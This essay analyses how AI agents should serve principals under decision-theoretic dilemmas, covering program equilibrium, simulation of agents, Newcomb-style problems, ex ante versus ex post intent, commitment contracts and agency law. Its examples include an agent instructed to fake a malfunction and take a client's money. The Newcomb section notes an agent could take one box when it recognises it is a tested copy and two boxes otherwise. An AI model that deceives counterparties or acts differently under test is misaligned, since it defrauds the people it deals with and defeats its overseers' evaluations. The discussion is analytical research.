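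*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can therefore prove the conditional "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this conditional can also prove P, so both programs find a proof of P and cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the system proves only true statements.

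Proofs are impractical for large neural networks, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the other program instead. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates without simulating. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average.

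At the well, an agent that always overdraws against this program gets 80 units 5% of the time and 30 units otherwise, or 32.5 on average. It would get 50 if it held back. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Being simulated gives the agent a reason to hold back, as the prospect of future seasons does for neighbours who deal with each other every year.

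*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two repairs are compatible, since simulation-based and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other. Both also restrain against an agent that always restrains, although the farmer could get 80 by overdrawing. A farmer who only wants water would consider this a fault, and AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses ways to avoid it.

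Simulation becomes harder with more players. If three farmers shared the well, each program would have to simulate two others, each of those would simulate two more, and the chain might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a common source of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop. They prove that simulation-based programs can then support almost every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, but that without the common source the programs cannot support some outcomes.

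Guessing how programs will behave when they can inspect each other is risky. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives examples of designs that look as if they would defect against each other but cooperate, and of the reverse.

### Paying to run a copy

In most dealings only one side can inspect the other, and inspection takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this situation using an example about trust. Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI agent to manage it. An honest agent would earn $50,000, which Alice and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have told the agent to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Since the agent follows Bobble's instructions, Bobble is its principal and Alice is the counterparty.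 The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars.

| | Honest agent | Dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot check, she walks out, because Bobble would gain by cheating anyone who trusted it. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run a copy of the agent and learn exactly what it will do. Let *q* be the chance that Bobble sends a dishonest agent, and *t* the chance that Alice trusts the agent without checking. Otherwise she checks, and trusts the agent only if it is honest.

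Alice trusts blindly: 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q*

Alice checks: 25(1 − *q*) − 7

Bobble sends an honest agent: 25

Bobble sends a dishonest agent: 150*t*

Alice is indifferent when *q* is 7%, and Bobble is indifferent when *t* is one-sixth. These values form an equilibrium in which Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000. Some dishonesty has to remain, because if Bobble were always honest, Alice would stop paying for checks, and Bobble could then cheat her.

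If the check cost $1,000, Alice would still check five times in six, but Bobble would send a dishonest agent just 1% of the time and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. If it cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk out. Even when checks are cheap, there is another equilibrium in which Alice expects dishonesty and leaves without checking. Kovařík and colleagues proved, under a mild condition about ties, that if distrust of the simulated side is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

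### When being simulated hurts

In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, they proved that simulation can never help the simulated side. Haggling over a price is similar. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $400 for a bicycle and has told the agent so, and the seller would accept $250. A seller who can run a copy of the agent, prompt included, can try higher and higher prices until the copy refuses. If the copy accepts $400, the seller asks for $400, and the buyer pays $75 more than the $325 that would have split the gain evenly.

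The same access would favour the buyer if the copy refused everything above $275 and the seller could not get it to accept more. Simulation can therefore work like the observable contracts that help delegates commit. In one game described by Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1 when simulation is impossible. If the simulator is certain to run the simulation, the simulated player can commit to a different action, and the simulator gets 1 while the simulated player gets 2.

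Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, and the first would then protect his share with a four-letter password. The second won't try to guess the password, because a wrong guess leads to jail. But if the second can run a simulation that reveals it, theft becomes profitable. The first partner foresees this and turns the project down, so neither earns the 100.

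Choosing the password at random would protect it, because a copy drawing its own random numbers would pick a different one, but the same randomness can destroy trust. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues studied a counterparty that learns only the odds of each choice the agent might make, in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). In their version of the story, Alice gains $20,000 from an honest agent and loses $100,000 to a dishonest one, and a check costs $2,000.

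If a check showed that the agent was honest 99% of the time, Alice would still trust it. The agent's principal can therefore lower its honesty to five-sixths, where she just breaks even:

5/6 × $20,000 − 1/6 × $100,000 = $0

Checking then wastes money, so Alice does not check. Without checks she cannot trust the agent, so she walks out as before. The result changes if she can secretly choose an arrangement with half the profit and a quarter of the possible loss. She prefers this arrangement once the agent's honesty falls below about 88%. The principal earns less from it and so has a reason to keep the agent at least that honest, and cheap checks become worthwhile again.

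### An agent that might be the copy

In Newcomb's problem, if the agent is an AI, the predictor can simply run a copy of it and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. This answers the objection, sometimes raised, that the problem is too vague to take seriously because nobody explains how the predictor works.

The possibility of being a simulated copy can change CDT's recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and cares only about how much money its principal really receives. Taking one box causes the principal to gain $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, while taking both gains the principal an extra $1,000 if it is the original.

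Expected gain from taking one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Expected gain from taking both: 0.5 × $1,000 = $500

So a CDT agent takes one box. This argument requires the copy to care about what the original receives, and an agent that acts for someone else may well do so, because the copy and the original have the same principal. But the argument fails if the agent can recognise a test. It could then take one box as the copy and both boxes as the original, and receive $1,001,000.

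Kovarik and colleagues applied similar reasoning to two agents in a prisoner's dilemma who first watch a simulation of their own encounter. A single simulation does not produce cooperation, because agents who have watched one know they are real, so they defect. Suppose the simulated agents also watch simulations, and each attempt to start a new one has a 1% chance of failing. No agent can then be sure it is real. The game becomes equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can some very unequal arrangements.

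### Language models that read each other's programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what programs will do by reading their code. For each of 239 programs written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when generic labels replaced the programs' names, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

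In a later experiment, agents running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each match, an agent could read its opponent's program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some also had to avoid deception, and others could deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Most of the direct code-reading happened in the first match. Later programs relied more on the opponent's past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often ending up as variants of tit for tat.

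Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types of agent spread, and found that which type won in the long run depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always did. These experiments concern short programs that the models wrote, so they do not show that anyone can read a model's own choices from its weights. A principal might still benefit from an agent that puts its strategy into a short program and lets the counterparty inspect it, if the agent is bound to run that program.

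### Signals of similarity

A counterparty may know only that two agents tend to think alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) tested what models do with this information. Nine models, most fairly cheap to run, played a one-off prisoner's dilemma with instructions to maximise their own points. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Each model was told how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and answered ten times at each level.

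When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

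The models' written reasoning often contained a calculation. Many treated the score *s* as the chance that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect:

Cooperate: 2*s* + 0(1 − *s*) = 2*s*

Defect: 1*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1

On these assumptions, cooperation is better when *s* is above 50%. This is evidential reasoning, and the models mostly presented it as a way to earn more for themselves, seldom as concern for the other player. The same method would lower the threshold at the well from 78% to 50%, because an agent that thinks differently is now assumed to always overdraw. So an agent's choice can depend on both its decision theory and what it assumes about dissimilar agents.

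The models were much less sensitive to where the score came from. In a follow-up with five of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the score came from random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. A counterparty could exploit this by claiming to be similar to the agent and then defecting, and the principal would bear the loss.

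When similarity was measured from the models' answers to moral questions or personality tests, their play captured about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores from a hard knowledge test led to almost none of that gain, because the models' answers differed so much.

### Whether real predictors are good enough to matter

Most principals can probably ignore all this, because a typical counterparty sees neither the prompt nor the random numbers. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 model assumes perfectly reliable simulation, and that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. They add that more capable agents in more complicated situations may be able to tell a simulation from reality. A prediction made under these conditions may be little better than a guess based on how people usually behave, in which case ordinary causal reasoning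 would serve the principal well enough.

However, how accurate a predictor must be to affect the agent's choice depends on the stakes. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box even if the predictor is barely better than chance. In the similarity study, a counterparty that knew only the model's name and the wording of the prompt could often have predicted some models' choices almost perfectly. Such a counterparty may know the agent's tendencies better than the agent does, because an agent that decides once has no record of what other copies chose.

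Newcomb-like problems can arise in ordinary deployments, most plausibly where many users rely on the same public model with similar prompts. The principal may have little control over how predictable the agent is. The vendor decides whether to publish the weights, and the principal can usually decide only what to put in the prompt and whether to share it.

Being predictable helps a principal who needs to be trusted, but it hurts one who has something to hide, such as the highest price they would pay or a willingness to give in to threats. Its value also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Suppose Alice runs a copy of Bobble's agent and finds that, once it had her money, it would reason causally and keep the money. She will refuse the deal, and Bobble will lose $25,000 because its agent would have made the most profitable choice for Bobble at that point.

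## What the principal would have wanted beforehand and what the principal wants now

Before Alice decides whether to trust Bobble's agent with her money, Bobble wants the agent to be honest. Once the agent has the money, Bobble would earn more if the agent kept it. Bobble wants profit throughout, but the most profitable act changes after Alice hands over the money.

A principal's ex ante intent is what the principal would have wanted the agent to do, judged before anyone knew which situation the agent would face. The ex post intent is what the principal, now knowing the situation, wants the agent to do.

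What the principal would have wanted beforehand usually matches what the principal wants now. A buyer who tells an agent to bid up to $300 for a bicycle, and then hears that the frame is cracked, wants the agent to stop bidding. The buyer would have said the same if asked in advance about cracked frames. In a case like this, the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each thing the agent might learn, and the agent can choose the best act for each term separately. As long as the principal's aims and starting beliefs stay the same, the earlier and current wants conflict only if what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

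### A coin that has already landed

Bobble is tempted to steal, and the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker would be breaking a promise. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a game that involves neither theft nor promise-breaking. A predictor called Omega, which never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The player first hears of the game when Omega appears, reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Omega won't come back, and paying will change nothing else.

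Valued before the toss, the two policies come out like this:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing, but an updateless agent pays. If Omega is equally accurate at predicting players who would pay and players who would refuse, paying is the better policy, judged before the coin flip, as long as that accuracy is above 50.5%.

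Nesov points out that, with advance notice, the player could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they refused. The game rules this out by starting after the toss.

Now suppose the player is an AI agent with access to its principal's bank account, and Omega predicts what the agent will do. If the agent phoned the principal at this point, the principal would presumably say to keep the $100. But the same principal, asked that morning which kind of agent to send, would have picked one that pays.

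A commenter on Nesov's post offers a version closer to ordinary delegation. A company has two lottery tickets left at $100 each, one of which will win $10,000. It calls on a homeowner who is out, so a neighbour, Bob, buys a ticket on the homeowner's behalf. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Others in the discussion agree that the homeowner owes it, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when Bob bought it. But because Bob chose before anyone knew the result, his case only supports judging a delegate's decision by the odds at the time, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't show that an agent should start paying for a gamble after learning it is lost.

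The argument for serving the ex post intent is that it fits Christiano's definition of alignment more naturally, since a fully informed principal wants the money kept. The argument for paying is that, before the toss, every principal would rather have an agent that pays. If a thousand principals send such agents, about 500 gain $10,000 and about 500 lose $100, while a thousand principals whose agents refuse neither gain nor lose anything.

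The unlucky 500 could still complain, so consider a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays earns $9,900 for certain. Yet a principal who accepts CDT would still say, if contacted after the toss, to keep the $100, because handing it over doesn't cause the larger payment. A principal who accepts EDT might say to pay, since paying on heads is evidence that the agent would have paid on tails. So an agent that serves its principal's ex post intent still needs to know which decision theory the principal would use.

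### An agent that knows more than its principal

An agent could know exactly how much its principal values every outcome and still fail to do what the principal would want done. Abram Demski argues this in *Policy Alignment*, a post from 2018. Choosing an act takes probabilities as well as values, and they can come from either party:

By the agent's beliefs: choose the *a* that maximises Σ P_agent(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*)

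By the principal's beliefs: choose the *a* that maximises Σ P_principal(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*)

Here U is the principal's utility, *s* is a complete state of the world, and the condition "*a*, *e*" means that the agent does *a* when its evidence is *e*. Demski calls any attempt to approximate the second formula "policy alignment". He compares it with updateless reasoning, with the principal in place of the agent's earlier self.

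He keeps the principal's beliefs and values together partly because choices alone don't separate them. Someone who ignores the risk of a flood may think a flood is unlikely or may not much mind the damage, and every choice they make could fit both explanations.

Demski's clearest example replaces Omega's coin with a digit of pi. The AI has the first million digits in memory when it starts up, while the principal knows a hundred at most. An odd digit counts as tails, and the digit is odd. The principal doesn't know the digit and considers odd and even equally likely, so to the principal a policy of paying is worth $4,950. The AI has always known the digit, so it expects that policy to lose $100. Demski makes the AI updateless, so updating can't explain its refusal to pay. The AI refuses because it reasons from its own starting beliefs, and its principal wishes it had paid.

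A commenter objects that this is the wrong account of helpfulness, because an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its principal, unaware of what the AI knows, would rather it didn't. Demski replies that whether the AI should buy depends on how far the principal trusts it about lotteries. A principal who thinks the AI's confidence is well founded will like the policy of buying tickets when the AI is sure, so a policy-aligned AI will buy the ticket, but a principal who thinks the AI is deluded has no reason to want it.

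The principal needs to trust the AI only slightly for buying the ticket to be worthwhile. With a $2 ticket and a $1,000,000 prize, it is enough to think that the AI would be right more than once in every 500,000 times it was this certain. So the lottery is less of a problem for Demski than it looks. But in the pi game, the principal may trust the AI's arithmetic completely and still prefer a policy that ignores it, because Omega set the payoffs by predicting whether the AI would use its knowledge. The lottery prize did not depend on any such prediction.

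The same commenter finds it strange that a principal who knows the AI has the digit would want it to behave as if it didn't. Demski answers that paying makes sense only from a standpoint that leaves the digit open, and offers another case. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take it all. If the AI already has a proof of what Omega does in its memory and reasons from it, it takes everything and gets $10, when it could have had $500. Another participant says that the proof shouldn't count among the AI's starting beliefs. Demski agrees that this is the problem. Some rule has to determine which facts the AI treats as open, and he proposes using the principal's own beliefs.

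One reader suggests that engineers compromise by letting the AI use its own beliefs but having it ask the principal whenever its choice would differ too much from what the principal would approve. This would help when an AI favours a plan its principal thinks disastrous, but it works badly for counterfactual mugging. A principal who hears that the coin landed tails will give the ex post answer. To learn the ex ante intent, the agent would have to describe the game but withhold the result, which is odd behaviour for a loyal agent.

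### What a causal principal would build

Suppose a principal who accepts CDT is about to have an agent built and expects it to face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. CDT's recommendation depends on when the predictor makes its prediction.

| What the predictor examined | Build an agent that takes one box | Build an agent that takes both |
|---|---|---|
| The finished agent | $990,000 | $11,000 |
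| The principal, before the building | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

In the top row, the principal's choice of agent causes the prediction, so a CDT principal builds a one-boxer. In the bottom row, the predictor has already worked out what this principal would build and has filled the box or left it empty. The probability *p* that the box is full is therefore fixed, and the principal builds a two-boxer. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named for the kind of agent that results. This agent takes one box if Omega examined the agent itself, and two if Omega examined its maker and inferred what the maker would build. Any agents it builds will keep the moment of its creation as the dividing line.

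Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads a person's DNA at birth. At any time after the birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes, however early the person starts planning.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same shift in an agent that will be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends changing the agent so that it will cooperate, but afterward CDT recommends against this change, although the agent's preferences are the same. In the well example, a supplier who follows CDT and chooses one program for both farmers' agents would make them show restraint, while a farmer who follows CDT and can reprogram only one of the finished copies would make it overdraw.

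A principal can consistently favor taking both boxes and prefer to build an agent that takes only one, because the first is a choice of action and the second is a choice of design. "What would you do here?" is therefore the wrong question for an agent to ask when trying to infer a CDT principal's intent. "What would you have had me do?" is better, but the answer depends on whether it refers to what the principal would have wanted beforehand or wants now.

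It is hard to say which date counts as "beforehand" for an AI agent, because several people build it in stages. Suppose a vendor trains a model in March, a counterparty studies the public model in April, and a user writes private instructions for it in June. A vendor who accepted CDT and cared about its users' winnings would train the model to take one box. A user who accepted CDT would tell it to take both, since nothing written in June can affect what the counterparty concluded in April. The vendor and the user want different agents even though they share a decision theory and an aim.

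Judging a theory as a design doesn't automatically favour the updateless one, either. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander measures a theory by how well a population would do if an outside intervention, such as education, made everyone in it follow that theory. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is still a causal one, which tells each agent to choose the act that it estimates would have the best outcome in its own particular case. A principal choosing a single agent would have to decide whether the effect of imposing a theory on everyone is the relevant measure.

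### Whose beliefs, and from what date

In counterfactual mugging, an agent would have trouble identifying the principal's ex ante intent in order to serve it. The principal never wanted the agent to pay, because the principal never knew the rules of the game without also knowing the result. The agent has to imagine a principal who knows the rules but not the result, and work out what that principal would choose.

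The answer is fairly stable for the coin itself. Paying is the better policy as long as the imagined principal gives heads a probability above about 1%, so it matters little whether the agent picks that morning or the previous year. It is less stable about what else might have happened. A commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let *n* be the chance, judged beforehand, that the player was going to meet No-mega and not Omega:

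Pay Omega if asked: (1 − *n*) × $4,950

Refuse Omega if asked: *n* × $10,000

Paying is better if *n* is below about 33%. No real principal has an opinion about *n*, so the agent would be supplying the number that decides what its principal "would have wanted". Demski admits the related difficulty that people's beliefs are probably incoherent and the AI would have to work out which of them are real. One participant in that discussion doubts that there are real beliefs to find, because a good philosophical argument could change the participant's own beliefs in any number of ways.

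Principals also can't form views about situations they can't describe. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant compares an agent's earlier and later selves to a weak principal and a powerful delegate. The earlier self can write down in advance how to respond to each observation the later self might make, but it can't do the same for theorems it has never thought of. If the later self will prove such theorems, the earlier self must hand control to something it doesn't understand, much as a person does with a more capable AI.

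Critics of updatelessness see a problem that choosing the right date would not solve. An agent that acts on new information can respond to the world, but a counterparty that foresees its responses can use them to steer it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does will always give way to one who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel. A driver who won't wait has to commit to driving straight based on existing beliefs, and if both drivers do this, they will crash. An agent can't solve the problem by looking at all the information and ignoring the harmful part, because its decision about what to ignore would itself depend on the information. There is also no rule, valid for all starting beliefs, that determines which information to act on, so two updateless agents with different beliefs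 may make conflicting commitments.

Negotiations have this structure far more often than they involve a predictor like Omega. An agent that strictly followed what its principal wanted beforehand could hold to a hard line that the principal would never have chosen if they had known a little more about the other side.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin try to keep the benefits of commitment without this rigidity. They distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. An open-minded agent doesn't abandon its policy merely because it has seen how things turned out. But when it thinks of a new possibility, it asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and switches to the policy that would have looked best given that probability.

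Their example is a game of chicken in which the agent's opponent predicts its policy and moves first. The agent gets 0 if the opponent swerves and it doesn't, −1 if it gives way, and −10 in a crash. Believing that the opponent is sensible, the agent commits to driving straight on and expects the opponent to swerve. The opponent drives straight on. Only now does the agent realise that it might be facing someone who never swerves whatever they predict. Suppose it decides that it should have given this a probability of one-half from the beginning:

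Always drive straight on: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5

Give way to an opponent who drives straight on: −1

A closed-minded agent sticks to its commitment, and an open-minded one gives way. Giving way is better whenever the probability is above 10%.

Open-mindedness leaves the agent open to exploitation. A sensible opponent who foresees all this can drive straight on just to make the agent consider that the opponent might be reckless, and the agent then gets −1 instead of the 0 it would have got by being stubborn. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can both follow the policy that looks best from its revised starting point and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would accept some exploitation. That seems right for an agent with a principal, since few people would want their agent to crash because it had once thought reckless opponents impossible. But a counterparty may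 then profit by telling the agent things, including true things.

The proposal can't be implemented yet because Macé and colleagues don't specify how the agent should set its revised probabilities. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the idea only as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on the evidence.

### Principals whose aims change

In the best-known story about obeying an earlier wish, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely. He tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he begs, they keep him tied, and nearly everyone thinks they serve him well.

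The Ulysses story supports the ex ante reading less than it seems to. Ulysses gave an explicit order, the song distorts his later judgement, and the crew actually saves his life by obeying. In counterfactual mugging, the principal gave no order, is thinking clearly, and gains nothing from the payment in the world as it turned out.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied a milder form of Ulysses's predicament. A person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. Someone who foresees this can bind themselves in advance, or make only plans they will later be willing to carry out. Nothing has distorted this person's judgement as the Sirens' song distorted Ulysses's, so it is harder to say which preference an agent managing their savings should follow.

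Lasting changes of values are harder still. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires. He can't reverse the decision once he has made it. He would like to accept, but he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew's solution is to choose by a weighted average of the values of the person's past, present and future selves. Suppose the arrangement is worth 6 to Fernando now and −10 to Fernando in retirement, on a common scale. If his present self has weight *w* and his retired self has the rest, he should sign up when

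6*w* − 10(1 − *w*) > 0

which requires *w* to be above 0.625. Much of the difficulty lies in setting the weights and in justifying the common scale.

Averaging the principal's earlier and later values would not help with counterfactual mugging. The principal values money the same way before and after the toss, so paying now loses $100 under every weighting. Only the principal's knowledge has changed. An agent therefore needs to find out why its principal's present wish differs from the earlier one to tell which remedy applies.

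Another of Pettigrew's cases counts against reading ex ante intent too literally. For years Blandine wanted to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. An agent that answered her mail according to what she would have wanted five years ago would accept the band's invitation, which can't be what faithfulness to her requires.

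A more defensible version of ex ante intent would use the principal's present values and understanding of the world, and ignore only the outcome of the particular gamble. Blandine's agent would then accept the university place, and an agent facing Omega's coin would still pay. But the case of the driver who suddenly thinks of reckless opponents shows that there is no sharp line between understanding the world and knowing the outcome of a gamble. Macé and colleagues also don't settle whether agents should be open-minded about values as well as possibilities.

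A principal could tell the agent in advance, "Pay if Omega ever asks," so that the agent doesn't have to work out what the principal would have wanted. But if Omega expects the principal to revoke that instruction after the toss, as the law often allows, it will predict a refusal and the principal will gain nothing from having given the instruction.

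## Binding commitments and the principal's right to revoke them

Cancellation matters to ordinary sellers as much as it does to Omega, the predictor in decision theory's thought experiments. A buyer who can cancel at will gives the seller little reason to reserve stock or turn other customers away. A binding promise is worth more to the seller, but it prevents the buyer from stopping a purchase that no longer makes sense. A buyer who uses an AI agent may need the power to cancel more than most, since the agent may have misunderstood the instructions.

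### Putting a price on cancellation

Suppose a principal wants goods for an event. They will be worth 110 if the event goes ahead, which has a probability of 0.85, and nothing otherwise. The principal will find out before delivery. The agent can place one of three orders, with these average gains for the principal:

Binding order at 90: 0.85 × 110 − 90 = 3.5

Order at 100, free to cancel: 0.85 × (110 − 100) = 8.5

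Order at 92, with a cancellation fee of 10: 0.85 × (110 − 92) − 0.15 × 10 = 13.8

The binding order has the lowest price but the smallest gain, because 15% of the time the principal pays 90 for something useless.

Whether a seller would offer the third order depends on how much the seller can get for cancelled goods. Call this resale value *s*. The binding order brings in 90, and the order with a fee brings in, on average:

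0.85 × 92 + 0.15 × (10 + *s*) = 79.7 + 0.15*s*

So the seller prefers the order with a fee if *s* is above about 69. If *s* is 80, the seller averages 91.7 and never gets less than the 90 that the fee and the resale bring in together. Both sides then do better than with the binding order, which would have sent the principal goods worth 80 that it had no use for.

With the same resale value, free cancellation at 100 would be even better for the seller, who would average 97, if the principal cancelled only when the event was off. But a principal who can cancel for free will also switch if a rival offers the same goods at 95. If that happens half the time, the seller completes only 42.5% of orders and averages 88.5, which is less than the binding order brings in. Under the third order, a rival would have to charge less than 82 for the principal to switch. An AI agent that keeps checking prices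 after it has ordered would find cheaper rivals more often than a busy person would, which makes its free-to-cancel orders worth less to the seller.

In a levelled commitment contract, either party can withdraw by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed these contracts for automated negotiation. A penalty of zero means no commitment, a prohibitive one means full commitment, and the parties can choose any level in between.

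The parties could instead write a contract that lists the events in which each may withdraw. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why this often fails. The principal may not know all the relevant events, or may find it too laborious to program them into the agent. Just 20 yes-or-no events give more than a million combinations. And if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about it. If the principal can cancel by paying a fee, nobody has to establish why it cancelled. The principal can act on what it wants after the fact at a known price, which also caps the cost of an agent's mistaken order.

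Fees create a problem of their own when both parties can withdraw. Suppose the seller may also cancel for 10, and the goods turn out to be worth 75 to the principal. Going through with the purchase at 92 loses 17, and cancelling loses 10. But if the seller cancels, the principal receives 10. Let *z* be the chance that the seller will cancel if the principal, who has to decide first, does not:

Cancel: −10

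Wait: 10*z* − 17(1 − *z*) = 27*z* − 17

Waiting is better if *z* is above about 26%. A deal can therefore go ahead even though both parties would gain by ending it.

Despite this flaw, Sandholm and Lesser proved that levelled commitment can give both parties higher expected payoffs than binding contracts, and can allow deals that neither would accept as binding, in a model where each party may receive a better offer from outside. This was not obvious, because new information can leave everyone in a game worse off. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player presses one of two buttons. Both players defect if the buttons are labelled, for a combined 2 points, but press at random if they are not, for a combined average of 4.5.

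### What agency law lets a principal undo

Courts have long had to decide when a principal can back out of something an agent did. American judges often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150 when others charge $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned couriers, but the assistant probably has implied authority to choose that one, because the matter is urgent and the choice is reasonable.

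Apparent authority depends on what the counterparty reasonably believes. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose a buyer tells a dealer, "My agent handles all my purchases," and privately tells the agent to spend no more than $250. If the agent agrees to $300, the buyer may have to pay it. But under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, the agent's acts alone never create apparent agency.

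Under the rules reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent". Authority also ends without notice from the principal once the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the act. This rule favours what the principal wants once the facts are known. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that learned the coin had landed tails would probably have no authority to hand over the $100.

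The principal's right to revoke has a narrow exception for what lawyers call a power given as security. For example, someone who borrows money may give the lender the power to sell the borrower's car if the loan goes unpaid, which protects the lender's claim. *Irrevocable Agencies* explains that the borrower cannot revoke such a power, and that it can survive the borrower's death. The power ends when the borrower pays the debt, when the lender gives up the power, or when using it becomes illegal or impossible. The exception does not help a principal who wants a stubborn negotiator, because the power must exist for the benefit of its holder or a third person, and a negotiator acts for the principal.

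Revoking an agent's authority doesn't cancel the contracts it has already made. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, nobody could rely on an agent, and principals would soon lose the advantage of having one. Under the 2010 text of California's Civil Code (on Justia), a person who deals with an agent in good faith, without actual knowledge that the principal has revoked the agent's authority, can still hold the principal to the deal.

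A principal who wants to make a binding promise can usually do so with a contract. The principal can dismiss the agent a minute after it places an order, but still owes the seller. A bargaining position is much harder to make legally binding. If an agent announces that it will never pay more than $250, its principal remains free to offer $300 the next day, just as the principals and delegates in Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game could renegotiate in secret.

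### Applying these rules to software

Legal scholars disagree about how well these rules suit AI agents. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways to control an agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make these systems more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

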